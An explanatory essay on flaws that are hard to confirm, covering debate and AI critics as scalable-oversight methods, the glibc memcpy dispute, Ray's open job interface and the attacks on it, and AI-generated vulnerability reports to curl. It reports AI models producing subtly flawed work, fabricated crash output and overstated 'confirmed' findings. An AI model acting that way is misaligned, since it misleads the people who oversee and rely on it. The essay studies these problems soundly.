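# Flaws that remain hard to confirm even after they are pointed out

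## Why confirming a flaw is expected to be easy, and what it takes

A flaw claim states that a particular thing has a particular defect, such as that a program crashes on a certain file or that one step in a proof does not follow from the steps before it. Finding such defects can take experts months. Confirming that a defect somebody else has pointed out is real should take much less time, and for some flaws it does. Suppose a student gives 79 × 103 as the factorization of 8,051. Multiplying gives 8,137, so the factorization is wrong, and the checker doesn't need to know the correct factors (83 and 97). Even the last digit is enough, since 9 × 3 ends in 7 and 8,051 ends in 1.

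Suppose a user reports that a program "sometimes loses data". The user may be right, but the developer doesn't know which data went missing, whether the user had saved it, what else was running on the machine or how often the loss occurs. A hundred runs without a loss are weak evidence against the report. If the fault occurs once in a thousand runs, a hundred runs will all be clean about nine times out of ten. The developer needs roughly 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once, assuming the test machine resembles the user's in the ways that affect the fault.

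Unlike the user's report, the student's error comes with a witness, which is something that lets other people check a claimed flaw directly. An input that crashes a program is a witness, and so is a counterexample to a theorem.

### Where the expectation comes from

Confirming a flaw is expected to be easy partly because of logic. To call a program secure is to make a claim about every possible input, and *SoK* (2024), a review of guarantees in software security, points out that no amount of favorable evidence can confirm a universal claim, though a counterexample can refute it. A program has a flaw if at least one bad input exists, so anyone who produces such an input has proved the flaw. Luu, in *Testing v. informal reasoning*, similarly quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra as saying that testing is a very effective way to show the presence of bugs. The same logic makes it hard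 for people to dismiss a false alarm, meaning a flaw claim that proves wrong, if it doesn't specify a bad input. To be certain it is wrong, they have to show that no bad input exists, which is again a universal claim.

In complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. NP is the class of questions where a "yes" has a witness, a piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) describes the open problem of whether P equals NP as whether a problem that can be verified in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time. Most people who work on it think the answer is no, which would mean that for some problems checking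 is easier than solving.

The idea has become important in training AI systems because a developer can reward a model for answers that pass a quick check. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the examples of sudoku and a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but which almost anyone can quickly see is working. The second example is weaker, because a quick look can show that the pages load but not that the site never leaks a password.

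### Debate and AI critics

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems that know more or can do more than their overseers. Several of these methods rely on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. The best known is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a human to judge directly. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge picks as the winner the agent that said the most that was true and useful. The proposal depends on its central claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

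Their example of counting prime numbers shows the mechanism best. Alice asserts that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. Bob says that she is wrong, but that alone helps a judge about as little as "sometimes loses data". The rules therefore require Alice to split her total: 15 primes below 50 and 11 from 50 up. Bob says the upper count is false, so Alice has to split that half too, and after about seven halvings they disagree over one number. Alice might now be committed to saying that 91 is prime, which the judge can refute by dividing it by 7. Counting the primes among all numbers of up to *n* bits means checking 2ⁿ candidates, but the debate takes only about *n* rounds, and the judge only has to add, subtract and test a single number.

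Suppose a judge *H* can run any polynomial-time check. By looking at one proposed answer *x* to a question *q*, *H* can settle questions of the form "there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) accepts", which make up the class NP. If an opponent can reply with *y*, the form becomes "there is an *x* such that for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts". With a polynomial number of alternations, perfect play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

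Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies and leave the central claim to be tested by experiment. They also write that a flaw in an answer may be too hard to judge, and that a claimed flaw can have flaws of its own, so the debate has to continue for more than one round. The primes example works because a wrong total must be wrong in one half or the other, and because Bob can tell which, which is a demanding requirement. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note that the original framework assumed an honest debater able to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, and they designed protocols in which a polynomial number is enough. Researchers are still developing and questioning the proposal, as in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), which came out of a collaboration with the Australian AI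 Safety Institute.

A simpler scheme gives the human judge an AI critic, a model that points out flaws in another's work. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), models wrote critiques of text summaries, and each human evaluator saw eight critiques beside the summary. OpenAI worried that models might learn to produce work that looks good to people but contains errors they systematically miss. The evaluators noticed more flaws when they had the critiques, but a summary takes only about ten minutes to evaluate, which OpenAI names as an important limitation. The models could also sometimes tell that an answer was flawed without being able to say what was wrong with it, which leaves a judge with no specific flaw to check. Jan Leike, one of the researchers, says in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that if a second model points out potential bugs in a large code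 base, deciding whether each one is a bug will be much easier than finding it would have been.

### The argument under Wentworth's post

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argues against the general form of this principle in a post titled *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He says people take the intuition from NP, which is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. The principle then reduces to the claim that verification is easier than generation when verification is easy. His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. Anyone can write such a program, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

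Commenters objected that this puts the burden on the wrong party, since whoever supplies the program can also supply a proof that it halts, and the recipient can reject anything too hard to follow. One of them granted that showing code to be free of security holes is extremely hard, but thought that a correct claim about one particular hole is in practice quite easy to verify. This commenter thought that verifying such claims is what matters, because overseers will have AI systems to point out the holes, and asked for a counterexample in which a piece of software has a vulnerability whose existence is really hard to verify.

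The reply was that nobody should expect to have noticed one. If a flaw resists confirmation, then people will also have trouble recognizing it as a real flaw that resists confirmation, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence. For indirect evidence the reply turned to juries, whose unreliability suggests that one lawyer can expose a hole in another's argument and leave the jurors unable to tell. (Someone else in the thread doubted this, reasonably, since jurors may misunderstand the criteria for a verdict or simply ignore them.)

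The first commenter answered that difficulty comes in degrees, so one can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to recognize, or that only a specialist can evaluate. Software also has a ground truth. If Alice claims a vulnerability and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can demonstrate it by attacking the system. The commenter had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and found the tricks fairly easy for laypeople to recognize once pointed out.

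The point about degrees seems right to methodical skeptics and optimists alike, and it means that cases can inform what was a quarrel over principle. The appeal to demonstration is weaker. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, has an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, CVE-2023-51767. In September 2025, the subject line of the mailing-list thread *CVE-2023-51767* (2025) still called the entry "bogus". Andrew Adiletta, writing for the researchers behind the claim, replied that after two years they stood by their paper, and that they would have left out any demonstration attack they had doubts about. The dispute doesn't show that the flaw is real, so it isn't quite the counterexample the commenter wanted. But it does show that publishing an attack need not end the argument, because a demonstration persuades only people who accept that it ran on the real system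 under relevant conditions.

One participant in the thread agreed that a specific problem is usually easy to verify, but added from experience that a bug can be hard to reproduce reliably even for someone who knows exactly what it is. Another suggested that the two sides were defending separate claims, both probably true. The first was that doing something for all inputs is harder than doing it for one. The second, the only one that concerns confirming flaws, was that picking out a noteworthy example is harder than verifying that it is noteworthy.

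Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. His best guess is that Paul Christiano, a co-author of the debate proposal, believes verification is generally easy, and he traces most of their disagreement to that belief. Many of the examples there and in the comments are about judging a whole product, such as a refrigerator, but one applies directly to claims about flaws. In it, a hundred workers each build one part of an expensive product that works only if every part is right. When the product fails, everyone agrees that it has a flaw, but the worker who built one connector can't tell whether that connector was to blame, because isolating the faulty part would be a large and expensive project.

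### Four conditions for cheap confirmation

The four conditions below are meant for comparing cases, and none of the works named so far proposes them as a list. Each can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

For a flaw to be easy to confirm, the person who reports it must give specific evidence that others can check. Colleagues would need a week to check an accountant's claim that the books are off, but only a minute to check that invoice 4417 appears twice.

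People also need to agree on a specification, which is a written or unwritten understanding of what the thing should do. For example, a calendar program might move a February 29 birthday to March 1 in non-leap years. If one user reports this as a bug and another relies on it, no test can show which of them is right.

Confirming a flaw requires reproducing it, which means making the reported failure happen again under known conditions. But an elevator that stuck between floors on one humid afternoon in August may run perfectly for the inspector in October.

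Finally, the judge must be able to follow the claim. If a translator tells a publisher who reads no Hungarian that a translated sentence reverses the author's meaning, the publisher can look at the sentence but still has to take somebody's word for it.

A good witness can make up for a weak judge. Irving and colleagues observe that a novice who couldn't evaluate a single move by a strong Go program can still count the score at the end of a game. Nothing similar makes up for a missing specification, because a witness only shows what happened, and the parties may already agree on that.

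Mathematicians can hand part of the judge's work to a computer through formalization, which means rewriting mathematics in a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean is a widely used programming language and proof checker for this. Such a checker is called an interactive theorem prover, which *how to solve secure program synthesis* describes as a totally deterministic system with no AI in it. Anyone can rerun the check and see the same step fail, so a reader needs less expertise to confirm the failure. A person still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it expresses the intended theorem. In Lean, for instance, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and the statement that (*a* − *b*) + *b* always equals *a* looks true but is false. For software, one commenter on Wentworth's later post says that writing down what one wants in a formal language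 takes at least as much effort as writing the code.

### Real, serious, repairable

People who argue about a flaw are often arguing about different questions: whether the flaw is real, whether it matters, and whether anyone can repair it.

Reports on AI systems that search for security holes show how easily an answer to one of these questions can be mistaken for an answer to another. Anthropic reported that security contractors agreed with its Mythos model's severity ratings 89 percent of the time. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* calls this impressive but incomplete, because the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output is unknown, and because independent researchers examining similar models found that an AI able to detect nearly every real bug also reports plausible vulnerabilities in correct code. The 89 percent figure measures agreement about how serious the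 reported flaws are, not how many of the model's raw reports describe real flaws.

People can also mistake repairing a flaw for showing that it never existed. Irving and colleagues explain debate with an argument about a vacation, in which Alice rules out Bali because the passport won't arrive in time and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. Alice's obstacle is real, even though Bob has found a way around it. In mathematics, the corresponding distinction is between a gap and a fatal error. A gap is a step that nobody has justified, whether or not a justification exists. A fatal error can't be repaired without giving up the claimed theorem or the method. A critic who shows that a step lacks a justification has confirmed a gap, and was still right if the author repairs the proof a year later by supplying one.

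## Bug or intended behavior: the C library's memcpy and Ray's open job interface

People can agree about what a program does and still disagree about whether it has a flaw, because they have different ideas of what it should do. In 2010 a change to a basic Linux library garbled the sound in a browser plug-in, and developers argued for months over which of the two programs was wrong. In 2023 the company behind Ray, a program for running AI workloads on many machines, rejected a report that strangers could send Ray commands. In both cases anyone could reproduce the behavior, but reproducing it couldn't establish what the program should have done.

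### Copying six letters

C programs constantly copy data from one part of memory to another, usually by calling a function named memcpy. The caller gives it a destination, a source and a number of bytes. On most Linux systems, memcpy comes from glibc, the GNU project's version of the standard C library.

If the source and destination overlap, the order of copying matters. Suppose eight memory cells hold xxABCDEF and a program must move the six letters two cells to the left, so that the first six cells hold ABCDEF. A forward copy starts with A, and a backward copy starts with F.

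| Step | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | xxABCDEF | xxABCDEF |
| 1 | AxABCDEF | xxABCFEF |
| 2 | ABABCDEF | xxABEFEF |
| 3 | ABCBCDEF | xxAFEFEF |
| 4 | ABCDCDEF | xxEFEFEF |
| 5 | ABCDEDEF | xFEFEFEF |
| 6 | ABCDEFEF | EFEFEFEF |

The forward copy leaves ABCDEF in the first six cells, as intended. The backward copy leaves EFEFEF, because its first two steps write over D and C before reading them. If the program moves the letters to the right instead, only the backward copy works. Another C function, memmove, avoids the problem by comparing the two addresses and choosing the safe direction.

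The C standard leaves the result of an overlapping memcpy undefined, so a library can do anything in that case and still comply. In its rationale for the standard, ANSI, the American standards institute, gives two arguments that it calls contradictory but compelling. A copying function should work correctly even when the blocks overlap, but it should also be fast, and checking for overlap wastes time when the programmer knows the blocks can't overlap, as programmers often do. The committee therefore required both memmove, which handles overlap, and memcpy, which doesn't have to, and let programmers choose.

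When somebody asked on a C newsgroup why one function wasn't enough, Gwyn (1988), in *memcpy vs. memmove*, gave much the same explanation. He also made two remarks that turned out to matter 22 years later. A vendor could make memcpy another way of calling memmove, and some existing programs might depend on how their own system's memcpy happened to work.

### Five weeks to find the cause

On September 29, 2010, JCHuynh told the developers of Fedora, a Linux distribution, that music on a website sounded terrible in Fedora 14 (*Strange sound on mp3 flash website*, 2010). The same version of Adobe's Flash plug-in had worked in Fedora 13. Other users soon heard the distortion too, so it was easy to reproduce, but nobody knew which program caused it. JCHuynh had mistakenly filed the report under an unrelated music program. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, had the same problem and guessed that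 Flash was converting badly between sample rates. Someone else suspected the sound driver.

Users narrowed down the cause of the distortion by swapping one component at a time. An older kernel or sound library made no difference. On October 30, Michael Young found that replacing glibc alone turned the distortion on or off. The sound was good with one build and bad with the next, whose changelog included a faster memcpy for several Intel processors.

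The distortion disappeared when people ran Flash under Valgrind, a tool that watches a running program for memory errors, because Valgrind substitutes its own memcpy, which handles overlap safely. But Valgrind also logged the faulty call. On November 6, Sitsofe Wheeler posted a log in which Flash called memcpy to move 1,280 bytes to an address 1,024 bytes lower, so the two blocks shared 256 bytes. A strictly backward copy would fill the first fifth of the result with a duplicate of the last fifth, which is the EFEFEF problem on a larger scale.

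This was about the best evidence a software developer could ask for. It included the call, the addresses and the size, and according to the manual for memcpy, the areas should not overlap. Torvalds wrote a short replacement that always copied forward, and the sound recovered. Tracing the fault had taken more than five weeks, even though many people could reproduce the sound problem at will.

### Two specifications

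Andreas Schwab, who was responsible for glibc in Fedora, responded to the discovery with "Tell adobe." Fedora closed the report as "not a bug".

Torvalds agreed that calling memcpy on overlapping memory was invalid code, but he objected that a library update had broken a program that worked for users. In the thread under JCHuynh's report, he explained that the Linux kernel has a strict rule against such regressions. If programs come to depend on an unintended side effect, the kernel's developers try to preserve it unless they have a major reason not to. Schwab replied that the only stupidity was software "violating well known rules that have existed forever." Torvalds later wrote that standards are paper, and that users don't care whose fault it is.

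The argument involved two claimed flaws. The first was that Flash called memcpy incorrectly, which the log had confirmed and neither man denied. The second was that glibc had a bug, and whether it did depended on whether its specification was the C standard alone or also included what existing programs had come to rely on. The title of a notice on the Linux news site LWN, *Glibc change exposing bugs*, implied that Schwab was right, since a change can only expose bugs that are already there.

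Part of the dispute was about speed, which people could at least measure. Ma Ling, an Intel engineer, explained that copying backward can be faster because it avoids some unnecessary waits. A processor can begin a read before an earlier write has finished if the two use different addresses. But it compares only part of each address, so it can treat two different addresses as the same and delay the read. Ling reported a speedup of 1.83 times on one Intel processor, and of up to 1.5 times on another for blocks of 1,024 bytes.

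Torvalds had timed his own simple version on blocks the size Flash was copying. It was slightly faster than glibc's when the data was already in the processor's cache. Otherwise the results were noisy, and his version won six runs out of ten. These measurements don't refute Ling's. Torvalds acknowledged that he had tested only two cases, and one commenter objected that the change was supposed to help small processors, which Torvalds probably wasn't using.

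A library can copy backward and still check for overlap first. Torvalds (2011) proposed a version that did this in his later report to glibc's developers, *memcpy acts randomly (and differently) with overlapping areas*. Copies of less than 80 bytes already read all their data before writing any of it, so they were safe without a check. For larger copies, he argued, the couple of extra processor cycles would make no difference. If he is right, leaving out the check broke users' programs and saved almost no time, however fast backward copying may be.

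The library's defenders had better arguments than speed. Jakub Jelinek, who also worked on glibc, pointed out that the rule against overlap was in the 1990 and 1999 C standards, and that glibc promises backward compatibility only to correctly written programs. A commenter asked which accidental behavior the library was supposed to preserve. For example, a program can write "abc" at the start of a buffer and fill the rest with abcabcabc by using a forward memcpy to copy the buffer onto itself three places to the right. Making memcpy behave like memmove would fix Flash but break that program. Another commenter observed that an overlap may mean the programmer got the size wrong, in which case a safe copy would hide that mistake.

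Fedora's developers also disagreed about the change for reasons that had little to do with C. In *Fixing the glibc adobe flash incompatibility*, a ticket for Fedora's steering committee, one side wanted to reverse the change until Adobe released a fix, since users needed Flash regardless of what anyone thought of proprietary software. The other side answered that Fedora had never supported proprietary software, and that people could use the 32-bit version of Flash, which didn't have the problem.

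But other programmers had made the same mistake as Adobe. Torvalds said he had made it himself in Git, the program many developers use to track changes to code. In squashfs, a compressed file system, programmers had used memcpy on data that couldn't overlap, and later changes to the code made overlap possible. Felipe Contreras modified glibc so that any overlapping memcpy would crash the program that called it, then ran his Fedora system with the modified version. Two of the system's own components crashed, including its sound server, though the test didn't show how many of those overlaps would have damaged data.

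Torvalds's best argument, which would apply even if every programmer knew the rule, was that the new memcpy behaved differently on different processors. A developer could test a program thoroughly and still have it fail on a customer's machine.

### The compromise, and what glibc did later

Ulrich Drepper, glibc's maintainer, didn't want incorrect programs to determine how the library worked. In the discussion at Sourceware, which hosts glibc's bug reports, he blamed such programs on "people who should never have been allowed to touch a keyboard". But he was willing to protect existing ones. A compiled program records which version of each library function it needs, so glibc could supply two functions under one name. Drepper (2011) confirmed that old programs calling memcpy would get memmove, while newly built ones would get the new memcpy. According to the Linux man-pages, the system's reference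 manual, glibc introduced this arrangement in version 2.14.

One participant objected that if a developer rebuilt a faulty program, even without changing a line, the fault would return. Drepper thought it was irresponsible to rebuild a program without retesting it. Torvalds accepted that the compromise repaired the immediate damage, but still couldn't see why new programs should get a function whose behavior depended on the processor.

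Fedora closed the report again in July 2011, this time as fixed by an update. That summer, users found that a test version of Flash 11 no longer had the problem either. Developers had now changed both programs, but neither side had conceded that its own was at fault. As late as 2017, a commenter defended the original change, arguing that it had led people to discover several bugs that would otherwise have kept spreading.

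In 2016 H.J. Lu, who had written the patch for Drepper's compromise, sent glibc new copying routines for 64-bit Intel-type processors. Lu (2016), in *Add x86-64 memmove with unaligned load/store and rep movsb*, made memcpy an alias of memmove because checking for overlap added little overhead on large blocks and was unnecessary on small ones. Torvalds had asked for this design, but Lu justified it by its low overhead. Debian's *memmove-vec-unaligned-erms.S*, from the much later glibc 2.41, still makes memcpy the same as memmove by default.

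Sourceware's *Copying Strings and Arrays*, a chapter of the glibc manual, still says that the behavior of memcpy is undefined if the blocks overlap. Flash's mistake is therefore still a mistake by the manual's definition, although a programmer who makes it today may never notice it on an ordinary Linux computer.

### Ray and the "disputed" mark

Ray is open-source software that spreads computing jobs across a cluster of machines, and companies use it to train and run AI models. Anyscale, the company Ray's creators founded, maintains it. To submit a job, a user sends the cluster a command to run. By default, Ray didn't require a password or any other proof of identity, so anyone who could reach the job interface over a network could run programs on the cluster.

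In 2023, security researchers reported Ray's open job interface as a vulnerability, and it became CVE-2023-48022 in the public catalog that also lists the disputed OpenSSH flaw. The behavior can be demonstrated quickly, with one request from a stranger. Anyscale didn't deny that the request would work. It said that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, and that its documentation told them to keep clusters inside a protected network. The company fixed other flaws reported around the same time but left this one unchanged as a design decision. It acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree, and said it would add authentication in a future release as an extra layer of protection.

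The catalog marked the entry "disputed", which means that one party disagrees with another's claim that something is a vulnerability, and the CVE program takes no position on who is right. The mark describes the situation fairly to a reader, but an automated scanner, which compares an organization's software with lists of known vulnerabilities, must either raise an alert or not. If it skips disputed entries, an organization with an exposed Ray cluster gets the same clean result as one whose cluster is behind a firewall.

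Oligo Security, which sells security software, argued in *ShadowRay* (2024) that this had happened. It wrote that many scanning tools didn't flag the entry, and that attackers had been breaking into exposed clusters for months to mine cryptocurrency and collect passwords and access keys. Anyscale responded by releasing a tool that helps users check whether their clusters are open to the internet. In *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025), Oligo described a newer campaign in which attackers used compromised clusters to find and infect others. Oligo has a commercial interest in such findings, but the attacks don't depend on any subtle technical claim, because an open job interface runs an attacker's commands just as it runs its owner's.

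The attacks on Ray show that its open job interface is dangerous when people expose it, which Anyscale's own warning already implied. They are also evidence that users can't be relied on to follow such a warning. That makes a strong case for requiring authentication by default and for having scanners raise an alert, whether or not the missing check is called a bug. The attacks can't settle whether Ray violated its specification, because Anyscale specified that Ray should run inside a protected network, and the victims' clusters weren't in one.

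Ray's developers have since added optional authentication with access tokens. As with memcpy, they could change the software without agreeing that the old behavior was a flaw.

### How often a "bug" is something else

Disagreements this long are unusual, but developers often file something as a bug that turns out not to be one. In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) examined more than 7,000 issue reports from five open-source projects by hand. They reclassified each report under a fixed set of rules, based on what it described and what the developers did about it. About a third of the reports labeled as bugs had led to something other than a bug fix, such as a new feature, updated documentation or reorganized code.

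That figure includes mislabeled reports that never led to a dispute like the one over memcpy. A user may simply have picked the wrong label from a menu, or not known that a missing feature was never promised. The figure also depends on how the researchers chose to define a bug, and Torvalds and Schwab would presumably have sorted some reports differently.

The labels matter because many studies use them to predict where bugs will occur. Such a study typically finds the reports labeled as bugs, traces each one to the files developers changed in response, and counts those files as defective. Herzig and his colleagues found that, on average, 39 percent of the files marked defective this way had never had a bug. A model trained on such records would partly learn to predict which files developers will improve.

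## Vulnerability reports to curl and the cost of checking them

Before developers can argue about whether some behavior is a bug, one of them has to check whether the program really behaves that way. For curl, a free program and code library that transfers data over the internet, this work falls to very few people. Daniel Stenberg, who has led the project for almost thirty years, names seven members of its security team, including himself, in his 2026 slides on curl's security. *Open source security in spite of AI*, Brockmeier's (2026) LWN report on a talk Stenberg gave that February, cites his estimate that curl runs in up to 30 billion places, including phones, cars and game consoles. Because so many copies are in use, the team generally puts security reports ahead of all other work.

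The project began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). People submitted them through HackerOne, a website that connects security researchers with software makers, and could earn from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. By the start of 2024 the project had received 415 reports, Stenberg writes in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. The team had confirmed 64 of them (about 15 percent) as vulnerabilities. Another 77 mostly described ordinary bugs, and the remaining 274 described neither. Stenberg didn't mind the bad reports much at that point, because he could usually spot them quickly.

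Then people began asking AI chatbots to find flaws in curl and sending in the answers. In his talk, Stenberg estimated that one report in six used to be real, but that only one in 20 or 30 now was. In January 2026 seven reports arrived within sixteen hours. Some described true bugs, so the team spent a good while on them, but none turned out to be a vulnerability. The seven reports brought the year's total to twenty by January 16, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*, one of his regular emails about the project. Ten days later he announced that the payments would stop at the end of the month.

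### An overflow that couldn't happen

On December 28, 2023, a HackerOne user called hackers_ reported a flaw in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol that keeps a two-way connection open between a program and a server. HackerOne later published the report as *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling*. A buffer is a fixed amount of memory set aside for data, and attackers can sometimes run their own code by making a program write past the end of one. The report linked to the line at fault, proposed a fix and was written in good English. Stenberg thought it looked better than most first reports.

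He first had to find the line, and curl did call strcpy there, as the reporter had said. This C function copies text without checking whether the destination has room for it. Programmers have good reason to be suspicious of it, so the claim looked plausible at this stage.

The next step was to read the code around the call, a copy of which is in the source code of Fuchsia, a Google operating system. To open a WebSocket connection, curl generates 16 random bytes and converts them to text with base64, an encoding that uses four characters for every three bytes and pads the last group, so the result always has 24 characters. Just before copying the text into the buffer, curl compares their sizes and gives up if the text and its terminating zero byte wouldn't fit. Hackaday's *This Week in Security* (2024) also looked at the code and found its length checks robust.

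A maintainer also has to check whether an attacker could get bad data to that line. The reporter said to supply an encoded value longer than the buffer, but curl generates that value itself. Other reports fail at this step even when their arithmetic is right. *Integer Overflow in curl_multi_get_handles() Leading to Heap Buffer Overflow* described a counter that would wrap around to zero after about 4.3 billion simultaneous transfers. The reporter estimated that this would take about 32 terabytes of memory, and the project closed the report as not applicable.

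Normally the maintainer would then run the attack, but hackers_ hadn't included one. The report listed only three steps, and the last, observing that curl used strcpy without proper checks, just repeated the claim. Because Stenberg had no specific input to test, he had to satisfy himself that no input would work as an attack.

Nineteen minutes after acknowledging the report, he had read the code three times without finding an overflow. He asked the reporter, hackers_, exactly where it would happen, got an answer that didn't make sense, and asked again. After several more rounds, he closed the report that afternoon. The WebSocket code was still experimental and the paid program didn't cover it, so hackers_ wouldn't have earned anything even if the flaw had been real.

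### A faked crash

A May 2025 report, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, seemed to have everything the WebSocket report lacked. In it, a user called evilginx claimed that a malicious server could corrupt curl's memory through HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol. The server would tell curl that transfers 3 and 7 each depended on the other. The report included a modification for an existing server program, a script to launch the attack, and debugger output (a record of the program's internal state) from the moment curl crashed.

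The function where curl supposedly crashed didn't exist in curl, and somebody had made up the debugger output. Stenberg told his audience that he had wasted far too much time on the report.

If a report has no witness, the maintainer has to look for one or work out that there can't be one. A fabricated witness can take even longer to deal with. To run this attack, a maintainer would have to download the server program, apply the modification, build a copy of curl with HTTP/3 and start both. If curl didn't crash, the report might be false, or the maintainer might have used the wrong version of something. *Why does the #AISlop problem exist at #hackerone*, a post about this report, says that it was convincing at a glance but vague about the steps for reproducing the crash. With steps that vague, the reporter can respond to any failed attempt by saying that the maintainer set something up wrong.

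Searching for the function's name is quicker, but only for someone who knows where to search. The name begins with "ngtcp2", the name of a separate library that curl can use for HTTP/3 connections, so failing to find the function in curl's own code wouldn't be enough to show that it doesn't exist.

Asking the reporter for help can add to the work of checking a report. It's FOSS described how Stenberg asked a follow-up question and got another long block of AI-generated text. The reporter can produce such text in seconds, but Stenberg has to read it and check any new claims.

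### Hours per real flaw

Suppose checking a report takes *c* hours and a share *p* of reports is valid. The team has to check 1/*p* reports on average to find a valid one, so each valid finding costs *c*/*p* hours. If a check takes two hours, a fall in *p* from 15 percent to 5 percent raises the cost from about 13 hours to 40. At one valid report in 30, it would be 60 hours. (Two hours is an assumption, since the project hasn't published how long its checks take.)

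False reports also take longer to reject when they're better written. If 5 percent of reports are valid, there are 19 false reports for every valid one, so an extra half hour on each false report adds nine and a half hours of work per valid report. Stenberg had made the same point, without the arithmetic, under the heading "Better crap is worse" in his post about the WebSocket report.

Maintainers can save time by checking reports less carefully, but they may then reject valid ones. Suppose a hundred reports arrive, five of them valid, and a maintainer spends fifteen minutes on each and rejects 80 percent of the false ones but also one valid one. This first pass takes 25 hours, and full checks of the 23 remaining reports take 46. The total is 71 hours instead of 200, or about 18 hours per flaw found. But one vulnerability remains in curl, and the maintainers don't know how serious it is.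 They may not even know they missed it, because they closed that report in the same way as the false ones. The report then counts as false, which makes *p* look lower and quick rejection look more justified than they are.

If the faked HTTP/3 crash had taught the team to reject every report about transfers that depend on each other, for example, they would have rejected any report of a real flaw that curl announced in June 2026, *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF* (2026). When an application sets up such dependencies in HTTP/2, the previous version of the protocol, then resets the transfer and closes it, curl uses memory it has already freed. Anyone can check this by running curl under Valgrind, the tool that revealed Flash's misuse of memcpy. AI security analyzers can also dismiss valid reports, which Stenberg listed among AI's harms in the slides for his February talk, *Open Source Security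 in spite of AI*.

If it takes 40 hours of checking to get one valid finding, checking is worthwhile only if the finding is worth at least that much of the team's time. A flaw that lets strangers take over phones clearly is, but one that appears only when a programmer combines five options nobody uses together may not be.

### Good AI reports and the Mythos scan

While Stenberg was complaining about AI-generated reports, he was also fixing bugs that AI had found. In the same talk, he said that AI tools had found more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by May 2026, AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to 200 to 300 fixes in eight to ten months, and that probably a dozen or more of the findings were vulnerabilities. These tools can notice when a comment doesn't match what the code does, or when curl misuses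 a third-party library. Conventional analyzers can't detect such problems, and people get bored checking for them.

That post was mainly about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. Anthropic offered access to open-source projects, and after some delays someone else ran the model on curl for Stenberg. The report he received on May 6 covered about 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities".

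After several hours of work, the security team agreed with one of the five and rated it low severity. Another was an ordinary bug. The other three were false alarms about limitations that curl's documentation already described. As in the memcpy and Ray disputes, judging them depended on what curl was supposed to do. According to the report's note on methods, the model had rechecked every finding against the source code before recording it. "Confirmed" therefore meant that Mythos had reread the code and reached the same conclusion.

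One confirmed finding in five is slightly better than the 15 percent of human and other reports that the team used to confirm, but five findings are too few to estimate a rate, which would require controlled experiments. The scan also reported about twenty bugs that Mythos didn't classify as vulnerabilities, and almost none were false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing, since earlier tools had led to more fixes. He acknowledged that those tools had found the easy bugs first, and that he was judging the model on only one program.

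### Questions, bans, ridicule and no money

In May 2025, after a run of bad reports, Stenberg began requiring people who submitted reports to say whether they had used AI. Willison (2025) quotes the announcement, in which Stenberg also promised to ban anyone who submitted "AI slop", meaning careless AI-generated material. Stenberg said the project had not yet received a valid security report made with AI help.

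Asking reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banning people didn't do much either, because they could open a new account the next day.

Public ridicule worked somewhat better, though not well enough to stop the bad reports. It could also hurt people who had made an honest mistake. One reporter told Stenberg that his mockery had ruined their professional life. Stenberg thought this was exaggerated, since he knew the reporter only by an alias, but wrote that the person might be a teenager who had slipped up once. He still believed he was entitled to make fun of people who report flaws they don't understand and can't reproduce.

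Stenberg considered dropping the bug bounty payments in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), six months before he ended them. He worried that this would drive away skilled researchers and might not deter people who sincerely thought they were helping. Joshua Rogers, who is known for finding bugs with AI, supported the decision, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*. But on February 4, 2026, a few days after the payments ended, Stenberg reported that the early data showed little difference.

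By the time curl returned to HackerOne in March, after a few weeks of taking reports on GitHub, the nonsense reports had nearly disappeared. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) described more reports, and much better ones. When asked what the project had done, Stenberg (2026), posting as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". That may understate the project's role, since it had stopped paying for reports only weeks earlier and some people may have left as a result. But ending the payments wouldn't improve the remaining reporters' work or increase the number of reports, so better tools are probably most of the explanation.

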